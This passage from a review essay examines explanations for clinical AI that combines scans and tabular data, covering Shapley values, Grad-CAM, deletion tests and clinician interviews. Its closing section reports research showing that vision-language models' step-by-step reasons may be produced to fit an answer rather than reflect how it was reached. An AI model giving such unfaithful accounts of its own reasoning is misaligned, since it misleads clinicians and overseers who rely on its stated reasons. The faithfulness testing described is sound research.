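Some clinicians learn how a model behaves by experimenting with it. In a second paper on the same 16 Dutch interviews, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), one clinician describes entering an age of 70 for a fit 80-year-old to see how a more vital patient would respond to treatment. Changing inputs is a good way to learn which ones matter, but basing the patient's treatment on the result is riskier. The prediction would be for an actual 70-year-old, who may differ from a fit 80-year-old in ways the clinical data don't record.

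A model's explanation can also draw attention to something a clinician has missed. One of the four invented patients in Kelly's study was afraid of heights and bridges but had low scores on every questionnaire, so several psychologists were unsure what to recommend. The explanation showed that the prediction of a specific phobia came mainly from one answer, in which the patient reported having a phobia. "Oh, didn't see that," one psychologist said. This may be the clearest benefit in any of these interviews, because the psychologist could immediately check the answer against the patient's record.

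### Differences in role and experience

A common view is that junior staff need explanations most. In Rahman's study, the clinicians quoted as saying this were senior, and only three of the 14 participants had less than ten years of experience. Liedeker's physicians also suggested giving more detail to less experienced doctors. The view is plausible because someone who is still learning gains more from seeing the reasons for an alert, but junior staff are probably also less able to recognise a bad explanation.

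In the HIV clinic, views of AI differed by job. The doctors and nurse practitioners who prescribe treatment were more often sceptical and talked about who would be responsible for a wrong decision. They also cared more about exactly which variables had raised the risk, although one had no interest in the weights. Support staff and care coordinators tended to trust AI more to begin with, and wanted help with organising care and talking to patients.

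Clinicians' preferences may also depend on their specialty. Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, built several kinds of explanation for a network that detects dementia from MRI scans alone. These included written summaries of the affected brain regions and examples of how memory and thinking had changed in similar patients. The four radiologists and two neurologists who assessed the explanations preferred different kinds, but six people are too few to show what either specialty wants in general.

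### Is validation enough?

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) argues that doctors' trust in a model should come from rigorous validation and from studies of how it affects the decisions that doctors and patients make together, rather than from explanations. Medicine already works like this to some extent. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it helps, even though nobody fully understands how. They can't always fully explain their own judgements either.

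Many clinicians hold a version of this view. Nine of Rahman's 14 participants mentioned evidence or clinical usefulness as a reason to trust a tool, and six said they cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations. One of the Dutch clinicians wanted AI tools to go through phases of testing, as drugs do.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* responds that explanations help people keep control of a system, which validation alone cannot guarantee. A validation study shows how often a model is right across a group of patients, but it can't reveal that someone entered one patient's blood result in the wrong unit. The patient's doctor could catch that mistake, but might only need to see the inputs, not an explanation of how the model used them.

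Much of what clinicians ask for under the name of explanation is useful information that doesn't require a heatmap or a Shapley value, such as a description of the training patients, an error rate or the date of a blood test. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) notes that ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists use "explainability" for several related ideas. Validation is a better basis than explanations for deciding whether to adopt a tool. The case for explaining individual predictions is strongest when the doctor's judgement differs from the model's prediction, and it depends on the explanation accurately reflecting how the model made that prediction.

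Interviews can't show whether explanations improve decisions. Wu's participants saw a static mock-up with made-up risk levels, so we don't know how often they would open an explanation on a busy day. Kelly's psychologists all expressed some trust in the model before seeing how accurate it was, largely because it agreed with them and seemed to reason as they did. The 2026 editorial recommends comparing clinicians' performance with and without explanations while keeping the predictions the same. This would show whether clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice.

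### When the model also has a scan

There is little direct evidence about what clinicians want from models that combine images with clinical data. Nawaz and colleagues write that doctors may hesitate to act if they can't tell which input contributed most. This is plausible, but it is the reviewers' opinion. In *Explainable multi-modal deep learning for transparent cancer diagnosis* (2026), experienced radiologists said that explanations covering both the image and the clinical data made them more confident than explanations of the image alone. They liked it when the highlighted tumour matched the most influential clinical features. But confidence can rise even when the model is wrong, so this is weak evidence that the explanations are useful.

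The needs that clinicians described for other models suggest what to look for. The first is context. *Multimodal artificial intelligence models for radiology* (2025) describes a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in the brain using only the scan. Several times a day, it alerts radiologists to patients who have just had surgery, when some blood is expected. A model that also received the surgical history could avoid these alerts, but a radiologist would want to check that it had received that history.

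Clinicians also need to know when each piece of data was recorded. The HIV mock-up numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, which confused some of the staff. One asked when an entry about drug use had been recorded, since nobody updates such facts at every visit. The problem is worse when a scan and a blood test come from different times. If Mrs Berg's MRI were three years old and her p-tau217 result a week old, the model might combine them as if they were from the same day. Her doctor needs to see both dates and any missing data, such as her APOE result.

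The two inputs can also conflict. Suppose Mrs Berg's scan added 1.5 to the log-odds of amyloid and her blood test subtracted 1.5. With the other entries unchanged, the total would be −0.4, or a probability of about 40%. She would also get 40% if the scan and the blood test had both contributed nothing. In the first case, her doctor might repeat the blood test or ask a radiologist to look at the scan again. In the second, there would be nothing to recheck, and a PET scan might be the only way to find out more. The doctor needs to know how much each input contributed, and in which direction, to tell the two cases apart.

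## Which input drove the prediction?

If a model simply adds the scan's contribution to the clinical data's, as in Mrs Berg's original sum, her doctor can see in the list how much each input contributed. Most networks mix the two inputs before they produce a number, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing the prediction between them. The usual rule, the Shapley value, gives a sensible division, but the result depends on several choices that the doctor rarely sees.

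### Dividing a prediction in two

Suppose a different model estimates Mrs Berg's chance of having amyloid. Its developers run it four times, putting a neutral substitute in place of any input they want to treat as missing. The results (invented) are:

| Inputs | Log-odds of amyloid | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.0 | 27% |
| Image alone | 0.2 | 55% |
| Table alone | 0.0 | 50% |
| Both | 2.0 | 88% |

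Together, the two inputs raise the log-odds by 3.0. The image's part of that depends on the order. If the developers add the image first, it raises the log-odds from −1.0 to 0.2, a gain of 1.2. If they add it after the table, it raises them from 0.0 to 2.0, a gain of 2.0. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory and was meant for sharing a group's winnings among its players, is the average over the possible orders. With two inputs, and *v* for the model's output, the formula is:

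image's value = ½ [v(image) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(table)]

The formula for the table's value is the same, with the two inputs swapped. The image gets ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 2.0 = 1.6, and the table gets ½ × 1.0 + ½ × 1.8 = 1.4. The two values add up to exactly 3.0, which is one advantage of the method.

Each additional input doubles the number of combinations to run. Three inputs need eight runs and ten need 1,024, so developers can calculate exact values for a few whole inputs but usually have to estimate them for dozens of table entries. SHAP, the most common software for this, estimates the values from a sample of combinations when there are too many to run.

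### When two findings count for more together

The image alone was worth 1.2 and the table alone 1.0, which makes 2.2, but together they were worth 3.0. The remaining 0.8 is the interaction:

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(table) + v(neither) = 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.0 − 1.0 = 0.8

The Shapley value gives half of the interaction to each input, which is how 1.2 becomes 1.6 and 1.0 becomes 1.4.

A positive interaction means the model treats two findings as stronger evidence together than their separate effects would suggest. Mrs Berg's model might give a shrunken hippocampus little weight on its own, because the shrinkage could be due to ordinary ageing, but more weight when her p-tau217 is also raised. A negative interaction means the second finding adds less once the model has the first, often because the two contain some of the same information.

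The difference matters when one of the inputs is wrong. Suppose the clinic discovers that the table belonged to another patient. Without the table, the log-odds fall by 1.8, from 2.0 to 0.2, and the probability falls from 88% to 55%. The drop in log-odds is larger than the table's Shapley value, which was only 1.4. A display that gave the doctor all three numbers (1.2, 1.0 and 0.8) would make this clear.

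If interactions are usually small, developers can explain the image and the table separately without losing much. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, measured these interactions in models that predict survival with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Their data from 575 patients included microscope slides of tumour tissue and the activity of 12,778 genes, but no brain scans or blood tests, so the result may not carry over to a model like Mrs Berg's.

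InterSHAP is the interaction's share of the total. *MSCR* (2026) describes the usual version, which first removes the interaction from each Shapley value. For Mrs Berg, that gives 0.8 / (1.2 + 1.0 + 0.8), or 27%. Swift and colleagues compared four ways of combining the slides and the genes and found interaction shares of only 3.0% to 4.8%. The slides accounted for 37% to 44% and the genes for 52% to 60%. Even a design that multiplies the two lists of numbers together, which seems bound to produce interactions, had an interaction share of 3.7%. Swift and colleagues concluded that the two signals mostly add together.

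That conclusion is plausible for these models, but their design may partly explain the low figures. Separate networks condensed each slide and each gene profile before the models combined them, and the slide network averaged its results over the whole slide. This could have erased a link between one patch of tissue and one group of genes. The average interaction share also hides differences between patients, since its standard deviation was about as large as the average itself.

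Swift and colleagues also report that the more accurate models had equal or lower interaction. This finding is much weaker evidence because it rests on four models. The simplest model had an interaction share of 4.8% on the test patients but 1.05% in cross-validation, and that difference is larger than any difference between the four designs.

The formula printed in the paper also has a problem, because it halves the interaction but adds it to Shapley values that still contain all of it. For Mrs Berg, it would give 0.4 / (1.6 + 1.4 + 0.4), or 12%, instead of 27%. The team's software probably uses the usual formula, since it gave 99.7% on artificial data in which only the combination mattered, and the printed formula would have given about 33%. If the software does follow the printed formula, the true shares would be roughly twice those reported, but still under 10%.

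Training can also change the interaction share. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) added a reward for using the inputs jointly, and the share rose from 1.34% to 2.54% on MIMIC, a database of hospital patients. So a low share doesn't prove that the kinds of data are medically independent.

### Choices that change the answer

The result depends on what replaces a "missing" input, as it does for the contribution ratios in VT-Bench. In one of the glioma models, the interaction share was 3.0% when averages replaced the missing inputs, 3.5% with other patients' data and 12.1% with zeros. Swift and colleagues think the zeros inflated the share because they were unlike anything the model had seen in training.

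Testing a measurement's importance by setting it to zero can give a model values that no patient would have. *APOEFormer* (Nguyen, Woods and colleagues, 2026) used MRI, blood metabolites, blood counts, inflammatory markers and gut bacteria to predict whether people carried the Alzheimer's risk variant of the APOE gene. To measure the importance of a whole input, the study replaced the network's list of numbers for that input with zeros. For individual blood results, it set the original measurement to zero, although no living patient has a blood count of zero. The study had only 23 participants. The model classified 18 of them correctly, but answering "non-carrier" every time would have been right for 14, so its rankings of inputs would deserve little weight even if the zeros were realistic.

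The substitute matters even more when a patient is actually missing a test. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied a model that predicts whether mild cognitive impairment will become Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The model uses brain volumes from MRI, amyloid PET, spinal-fluid results, APOE genotype, cognitive tests and demographic data. Kamalov took 307 people with complete data, hid some of their tests and calculated how much credit the hidden tests still received.

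In one version, the model replaced each missing test result with the average. When the Shapley calculation also used the average as its starting point, the missing tests got no credit, because replacing an average with the same average changes nothing. When the calculation started from a sample of real patients instead, the missing tests got 17.8% of the credit, even though the model and its predictions were the same.

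Kamalov calls this phantom attribution. When real patients were the starting point, it made up 12% to 23% of all credit across five ways of handling missing data. It was lowest when the model received a marker for each missing test.

Mrs Berg's missing APOE result could therefore appear in an explanation as a contribution to the prediction. That would be accurate in one sense, since the filled-in value did affect the calculation. But her doctor would naturally read it as evidence about her genes, so the display should show that she hasn't had the test. The risk is greater for a missing PET scan, which received 7% to 21% of the credit when it was the only missing test, compared with 2% to 3% for a missing genotype.

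Developers also have to decide whether to divide the model's output or its accuracy among the inputs. The 1.6 for Mrs Berg's image is the amount by which the image moved the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. If she turns out to have no amyloid, the image moved it the wrong way, and a measure based on accuracy would count that against the image. Accuracy-based measures help a hospital decide which tests are worth collecting, but they can't be calculated directly for Mrs Berg because nobody knows whether she has amyloid until she has the PET scan.

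Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Lluna*, applied a measure of this second kind to a model that predicts dementia from MRI, PET and clinical scores. They split the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome among the inputs and their interactions. Across 50 test patients, the clinical scores contributed 0.23 on average, PET 0.18 and MRI 0.09. The interaction between the clinical scores and PET was −0.17.

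The scale alone can produce a negative interaction, so a negative value doesn't show that the clinical scores and PET contain much of the same information, though they may. If Mrs Berg does have amyloid, the logarithms of her four probabilities are −1.31, −0.60, −0.69 and −0.13, and the interaction is about −0.15, compared with +0.8 in log-odds. A probability can't exceed 100%, so once one input has brought it close to the right answer, the other has less room to improve it. An interaction is therefore hard to interpret unless the explanation also gives the scale.

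The remaining choice is whether to retrain the model without the input. Bai and colleagues hid inputs from a trained model, which shows how much that model relied on them. Retraining without an input shows how much worse predictions would be if a clinic stopped collecting it. This drop in performance is often smaller than the drop from hiding the input, because the new model can learn to get some of the same information from the other inputs.

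*Data-Efficient and Explainable Multimodal Survival Prediction in NSCLC Using Deep Image Embeddings* reports both kinds of result for lung cancer. SHAP values for the combined model attributed more of the prediction to the clinical table than to the CT scan. Separate models ranked patients' survival with a score of 0.631 from the table, 0.553 from the scan and 0.655 from both, where 0.5 is guessing. Dropping the scan would therefore lower the score by 0.024. Dividing the full gain of 0.155 over guessing with the two-input formula gives about 0.04 to the scan and 0.12 to the table.

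For a doctor looking at one patient's result, the most relevant measure is how much each input contributed to the finished model's output. This measure describes the model, not the disease. In *What are you looking at?*, Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025) put the image's share at 92% in one network and 67% in another, using the same eye photographs and patient data.

### Inputs that repeat each other

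Many clinical tables contain facts that are also in the image. The volume of the hippocampus is a number in a table, but software measured it from an MRI scan. Suppose the shrinkage in Mrs Berg's hippocampus is worth 1.2 in log-odds, and her table includes the volume. Three models could use this information in different ways:

| Where the model gets the shrinkage | Credit to image | Credit to table |
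|---|---|---|
| From the scan only | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| From the volume in the table only | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Half from each | 0.6 | 0.6 |

As long as the scan and the volume agree, all three models make the same prediction for every patient. Retraining one model from a different random start could shift credit from one input to the other, so the doctor would see a different explanation even though the prediction was still 88%.

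Overlap between inputs can also make an important finding look unimportant. In *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection*, SHAP ranked genetic data highest, followed by PET and MRI. Brain volumes and cortical thickness came last, which the paper attributes to their overlap with the scans. Someone who saw only the ranking might think brain shrinkage hardly matters in Alzheimer's disease.

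Hiding only one copy of the information can also give the model contradictory inputs. If a developer replaces Mrs Berg's scan with an average one but keeps her own hippocampal volume, the model receives a normal-looking brain with a shrunken hippocampus. No such patient exists, so the model's output may be meaningless. Bai and colleagues avoided this by hiding the MRI and everything measured from it at the same time. Clinics should likewise treat the hippocampal volume as part of the scan, even if it appears in the table.

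The rule doesn't work for age, which belongs in the table but also affects how the brain looks on a scan. The stroke network that Herzog and colleagues trained on scans alone appeared to use them as a proxy for age, so some of the credit given to a scan may belong to the patient's age. Moving the age column can't separate the two contributions.

*Fusion of X-Ray Images and Clinical Data* describes an osteoporosis model with both problems. The model combined information from chest X-rays with blood tests and other clinical data. In its SHAP ranking, age came first, the X-ray diagnosis second, sex third and the description of the X-ray fourth, followed by white cells, platelets, body mass index, blood glucose and calcium. The X-ray takes up two places, so its total contribution might be larger than age's. The ranking doesn't show whether it is, because it gives the average size of each contribution,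 and the two X-ray contributions may cancel out in some patients. Part of the credit for the X-ray may also reflect age.

### Separating shared from specific information

Another approach is to design the model to keep information found in both inputs separate from information found in only one. Researchers call the result a disentangled representation. *Bridging the gap between Performance and Interpretability* (Eijpe, Lakbir and colleagues, 2026) presents DIMAFx, a framework that uses this approach to predict survival in breast, bladder, lung and kidney cancer. Like the glioma models, it uses tissue slides and gene activity rather than scans and blood tests.

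DIMAFx first summarises each slide as a set of recurring tissue patterns and the genes as a set of named biological pathways. It then produces four groups of features. One comes from the slide alone and one from the genes alone. In the other two, called shared, the network adjusts the tissue patterns according to the genes, and the pathways according to the tissue. Training penalises statistical dependence between the slide-only and gene-only groups, and between those groups and the shared ones. SHAP values then show how much each feature contributed to the predicted risk.

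In breast cancer, the most influential features drew on both the slide and the genes. One combined solid tumour growth with genes that respond to oestrogen, which fits what pathologists know about the disease. This is more useful to a specialist than separate percentages for how much the slide and the genes contributed.

But "shared" here covers both information that the two inputs have in common, which a negative interaction would indicate, and effects that depend on their combination, which a positive interaction would indicate. The detailed explanation for breast cancer also needs care because it describes a combined model that did worse than two simpler ones on a score that corrects for patients whose follow-up ended early. A version of DIMAFx with only the slides did best, and a simple model with only age and sex came second.

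In *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) separate the two meanings by dividing information into what only one input contains, what both contain and what appears only when the inputs are combined. This avoids a weakness of accuracy tests, where removing one of two duplicate inputs may not lower accuracy. However, their final score counts only the information unique to each input, so if the table exactly duplicated the contents of the scan, both would score zero. They tested the method on artificial data and on general models for images and text, but not on medical models.

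### How certain is the division?

A value of 1.6 would change somewhat with different training patients. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026) put a range around such values. They train a separate model for every combination of inputs on one group of patients. They then calculate how much each input reduced the error for each person in a second group, whose outcomes they know. From these results they estimate a lower and an upper limit for a new patient, based on that patient's characteristics. The method is called conformal because it sets the limits from the spread of values among patients held back from training, without assuming a bell curve.

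A 90% interval should contain a new patient's value about nine times in ten if the patient comes from a similar population. If the interval for an MRI scan ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the scan would probably improve the prediction but might make it worse.

The team applied the method to 557 people in an Alzheimer's study, predicting a score for memory and thinking from amyloid, tau and the thickness of the cortex on MRI. Accuracy improved quickly up to two inputs, and adding the third helped little or made it slightly worse. For their main experiments, they report how well the selected inputs predicted the score, but not how often the intervals contained the true value.

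Chandy and colleagues also tested which inputs mattered in different groups. MRI was highly significant for women (p = 0.0002) but not for men (p = 1.00). This difference does not justify skipping MRI for men, because the test treats smoothed estimates from a fitted curve as independent measurements, which probably makes the results look far more certain than they are. The intervals are a better guide to one patient, but they cover only the variation between patients. They leave out the choice of scale and the overlap between inputs, either of which can change the contribution assigned to an input by more than the interval's width.

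## Do heatmaps, feature scores and written reasons describe what the model did?

Heatmaps, feature scores and written reasons partly describe what the model did, but nobody can tell to what extent just by looking at them. In tests from 2026, the better heatmaps marked regions that affected the prediction more than randomly chosen regions did. But many developers publish explanations without testing them, often because the results look medically sensible.

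### The usual display

Rauchmann, Laib and colleagues (2026) built a model that grades cognitive impairment as none, very mild or mild, using an MRI scan and four table entries: age, sex, years of education and the APOE gene. In *Multimodal Ordinal Modeling of Alzheimer's Disease Severity*, they explain the model with a heatmap of the scan and a bar chart of the table entries. The heatmap highlighted the hippocampus and nearby regions, and the chart ranked age and APOE highest. They conclude that the predictions rest on clinically meaningful features rather than spurious correlations.

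The displays don't support that conclusion. Age and APOE are the two best-known risk factors in a table of only four entries, so almost any working model would produce a similar bar chart. The paper reports no test of whether the highlighted brain regions affected the prediction. It attributes the heatmaps to the "MRI-based model" and the bar chart to the "tabular component", so the displays may describe two separate models rather than the combined one.

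### How Grad-CAM colours a scan

These heatmaps come from a variant of Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017. It uses the maps that the filters of a convolutional network produce:

1. The software runs the scan through the network and keeps the maps from the last convolutional layer.
2. For every point on every map, it calculates a gradient, which is how fast the output would change if the value at that point rose slightly.
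3. It averages the gradients over each map, which gives the map a single weight.
4. At each position, it multiplies each map's value by the map's weight and adds up the results.
5. It sets negative totals to zero, enlarges the grid to the size of the scan and colours it.

In symbols, if *y* is the output, A_k(p) is the value of map *k* at position *p*, and each map has *n* positions:

w_k = (1/n) Σ_p ∂y/∂A_k(p)

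heat(p) = max(0, Σ_k w_k × A_k(p))

Suppose a network for Mrs Berg's scan has only two maps, with weights of 0.4 and −0.2. At the hippocampus their values are 3 and 1, so the total is 0.4 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0. At the frontal lobe their values are 1 and 4, so the total is 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.4, which becomes zero. Her doctor would see a red hippocampus and an uncoloured frontal lobe. The frontal lobe counted as evidence against amyloid, but it would look the same as a region with no influence.

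Grad-CAM++, the variant that Rauchmann's team used, changes the third step by taking a weighted average of only the positive gradients. Both versions produce blurry heatmaps because the last layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels. In the mammogram networks that Jaheen (2026) tested in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, each cell of the Grad-CAM grid covered about 6 mm of the breast.

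### How SHAP scores a table entry

SHAP gives each table entry a Shapley value. With *M* entries, the score for one of them is

Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and the entry) − v(S) ]

where *S* runs over every possible set of the other entries, |S| is the number of entries in the set, and *v* is the model's output when it has only those entries. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly that set comes before the entry. If Mrs Berg's table has four entries, the set containing only her age comes just before her blood test in 2 of the 24 orders, so that comparison gets a weight of 1/12.

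If the model is a plain weighted sum, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. An odds ratio of 100 per pg/mL of p-tau217 corresponds to a weight of 4.6 in log-odds. Mrs Berg's result was 0.75 and the average in Liang's Florida group was 0.69, so her score would be about 0.3 (4.6 × 0.06). If the software compared her with healthy people whose average was 0.30, her score would be about 2.1. The bar for the same blood result would be seven times as long, although the model and its prediction had not changed.

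### Why the two displays can't be compared

SHAP bars have a unit, usually log-odds or probability. Adding all the bars to the model's average output gives its output for this patient. Grad-CAM's colours have no unit. In the simplest kind of network, which averages each map and adds up the weighted averages, the totals from the fourth step sum to the scan's contribution. But the fifth step discards the negative totals, and the usual rescaling of the colours then hides how large the positive ones were. A doctor therefore can't compare the influence of a red patch on the scan with that of a long bar for the blood test.

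*Explainable multi-modal deep learning for transparent cancer diagnosis* presents its heatmaps and SHAP bars as one aligned explanation because both come from the combined model. This is better than explaining two separate models, but it doesn't put the heatmaps and bars on a common scale. To do that, a developer would first have to work out how much of the prediction came from the whole image and how much from the whole table, then use the heatmap only to show which parts of the image contributed.

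### Scrambling the model and deleting the evidence

Two tests can show whether an explanation depends on the model. In the first, a developer replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and draws the heatmap again. The random network contains no information about the disease, so if the heatmap stays the same, it can't show what the trained network learned. Guided backpropagation, which traces positive gradients back to individual pixels, failed this test. In the second, the developer trains the network on shuffled diagnoses. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an explanation method has to pass both tests, but passing them doesn't prove its explanations are useful.

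The deletion test removes parts of the image step by step, starting with the most highlighted, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most highlighted parts first. Both tests need a random-order comparison, because confidence usually falls as an image disappears, whatever the order.

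The results of deletion tests also depend on what replaces the removed parts of the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven heatmap methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The network is a transformer, which processes an image as separate patches, so the software can leave a patch out of the calculation instead of painting over it. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for two of the methods, where lower is better.

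| What replaces a deleted patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| The scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Nothing (patch left out) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM barely beat random deletion, and HiResCAM, a modified version of it, did slightly worse than random. When the software left the patches out instead of blacking them out, both methods were clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues think the black patches were so unlike real scans that they disrupted the network regardless of where they were placed. A developer who tested only with black patches would have concluded, probably wrongly, that Grad-CAM's heatmaps were almost worthless.

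The shape of a heatmap can also affect its result on the deletion test. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) describes a method that located findings in medical images more accurately than the methods it was compared with, but did worse than most of them on deletion. The paper's explanation is that a finely detailed heatmap highlights scattered pixels, and deleting these damages an image less than deleting a solid block. If so, the test partly favors blurry heatmaps.

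### Sixteen methods on brain tumours

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, ran an early and unusually thorough comparison of explanation methods. They reviewed 102 papers that applied or proposed such methods for medical images, and found that at least half had not evaluated the explanations either by calculation or with doctors. Their own networks classified gliomas as lower or high grade from four types of MRI scan of the same patient, with an average accuracy of 88%. The networks did not use tabular clinical data.

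The team required that a heatmap reflect how the model reached its decision, and that doctors be able to tell whether the prediction is right by judging how sensible the heatmap looks. To find out what "sensible" meant, they surveyed six neurosurgeons, five of them still in training. The surgeons wanted a heatmap to highlight the most important type of scan as well as the right place on it. One surgeon spent 90% of their reading time on the scan taken after an injection of contrast dye, which makes some tumours brighter.

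Jin and colleagues then compared 16 methods. Grad-CAM uses the maps inside the network, nine others use gradients traced back to the pixels, and six change parts of the image and watch the output. The comparison included four main measurements:

- **Importance of each scan.** The team calculated a Shapley value for each type of scan from the accuracy the network lost without it. They then checked whether the heatmaps ranked the four types in the same order. A score of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.
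- **Known evidence.** In artificial images, the tumour's shape on the contrast scan always matched the grade, while its shape on a second type of scan matched only 70% of the time. When the two disagreed, the network followed the contrast scan 99% of the time, so the team knew which evidence it used. The score is the share of the contrast scan's heatmap that fell inside the tumour.
- **Deletion.** This is the advantage over deleting pixels in random order.
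- **Doctors' rating.** The surgeons rated how closely each heatmap matched their own judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1.

These are the results for five of the methods:

| Method | Importance of each scan | Known evidence | Deletion | Doctors' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| Input × gradient | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
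| LIME | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM | none | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.0 |

Most methods ranked the types of scan fairly well but were poor at showing which part of a scan mattered. Grad-CAM couldn't rank the scan types, because the network merges the four scans in its first layer and Grad-CAM produces one heatmap for all of them. LIME, which hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the results, did best on the deletion test, but the doctors rated it 0.1. They preferred SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, although only 3% of its heatmap fell on the evidence the network had used.

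Guided backpropagation scored best on the known evidence but was among the methods that failed the random-weights check. It may have scored well because it traces outlines, and a tumour has a clear outline. A heatmap can highlight the right evidence for a reason that has little to do with the model.

The heatmaps also failed the second requirement. On real scans, heatmaps for correct and incorrect predictions differed on average for 12 of the 16 methods, but the two groups overlapped too much for a doctor to use the difference to spot a wrong prediction. The surgeons barely agreed about which heatmaps were good, but their ratings are weak evidence because each surgeon saw heatmaps for only two patients.

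Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the 16 methods met the clinical requirements. This seems right for the artificial images, but their deletion test may underrate some methods because it erased pixels in only one way.

### Faithful heatmaps that miss the cancer

Jaheen's study, which used only mammograms, is a more favourable test of heatmaps. The networks classified lesions as malignant or benign after radiologists had found them. The software deleted pixels and filled each one from its neighbours to avoid unnatural gaps. In 94% to 99% of images, deleting the most highlighted pixels lowered the network's score more than deleting the least highlighted ones. The heatmaps from all three methods, including Grad-CAM, therefore carried some information about the networks.

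The most highlighted point in the Grad-CAM heatmaps often missed the cancer. It fell within 5 mm of the lesion for 58% of cancers in breasts with little dense tissue, and for 44% in dense breasts, where tissue that appears white on the image can hide a tumour. A heatmap that missed the cancer may still have shown what the network used, because the network may have relied on other tissue.

Similarly, in a malignant scan that Poolpol's team shows as an example, Grad-CAM and the other methods designed to explain a particular diagnosis all highlighted the lesion, but Grad-CAM's heatmap was the most diffuse. Across the test scans, Grad-CAM scored best on insertion and tied for best on deletion, though a doctor would probably prefer a neater heatmap.

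These results are encouraging for Grad-CAM, but each comes from a single dataset, and Poolpol's network was right only 57% of the time. Deletion tests also measure how a method performs on average, so a method can beat random deletion across a thousand scans and still mislead a doctor about an individual scan.

### Two explanations that looked right

In *Multimodal Fusion of Histopathology Images and Electronic Health Records*, Khandelwal, Ansari and Aslam (2026) combined microscope images of breast tissue with hospital records. They write in the limitations section that the images and records came from separate databases and different patients. The model therefore learned from one person's tissue paired with another person's age, illnesses and blood results.

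The paper also presents SHAP scores, in which age, other illnesses and certain blood results rank highest. Khandelwal and colleagues read this as a sign that the model had learned clinically plausible relationships, and call it a "direct model validity check". But they calculated the scores for a separate model that used only the records. The scores may describe that model correctly, but they can't show what the combined model did, or whether an unrelated person's blood results could help it classify a piece of tissue.

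The image network correctly labelled 163 of 354 dividing cells, but the combined model correctly labelled only 31 of 390. Khandelwal's team still credits the records with helping the model recognise these cells, because the AUC for them rose from 0.927 to 0.994. A clinician who saw only the sensible SHAP chart would have no reason to suspect that the combined model labelled fewer dividing cells correctly.

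In a second case, Yu and colleagues, who built AMF-MedIT, used a CT slice through the lower back and 423 table entries to predict heart disease within a year. They pretrained the image network by matching slices to tables, as Hager's team did, and repeated this with four different table networks. They then made Grad-CAM heatmaps of the same slices.

The heatmaps concentrated on the spine with two simple networks for tabular data, spread over irrelevant or blank areas with FT-Transformer, and covered muscle, fat and blood vessels with FT-Mamba, the network Yu's team developed. The team took this as evidence that FT-Mamba guides the image network better, since fat around the organs is a known marker of heart disease risk.

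The heatmaps could differ and still all be faithful, because each came from a separately trained model and the four models may have used different parts of the image. But the better-looking heatmaps did not go with better predictions. When the team joined the image and table features in the simplest way, as they did for the heatmaps, the AUC was 76.5% with FT-Mamba and 77.2% with the simplest table network, whose heatmaps had concentrated on the spine. A doctor who concluded from one of these heatmaps that fat was what mattered in the patient's scan might have concluded it was the spine if the team had used a different table network. Deleting the fat from the slices and measuring how the predictions changed would show whether FT-Mamba's model used it, but the team reports no such test.

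### Reasons in words

Written reasons are easier to read than a heatmap but no easier to verify. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, often with a step-by-step explanation. That explanation may have led to the answer, or the model may have produced it to fit an answer it had already computed. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning often made answers to questions about medical images less accurate.

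Researchers can test written reasons by adding a misleading clue and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) describes work by Moll and colleagues, who gave a chest X-ray model clues such as a fake radiologist's opinion or a leaked answer. Text clues changed the explanations more than image clues did, and accurate answers didn't reliably come with good explanations.

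Bhowal and Mahanta used a more direct test. They asked two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, questions about X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and kept each model's written reasoning. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the presence, side or size of a finding, and worked out the answer it now implied. Finally, they inserted the edited reasoning as if the original model had just written it, and let that model produce only the answer. If the reasoning described a mass and the edit removed it, the answer to "Is there a mass?" should change from yes to no.

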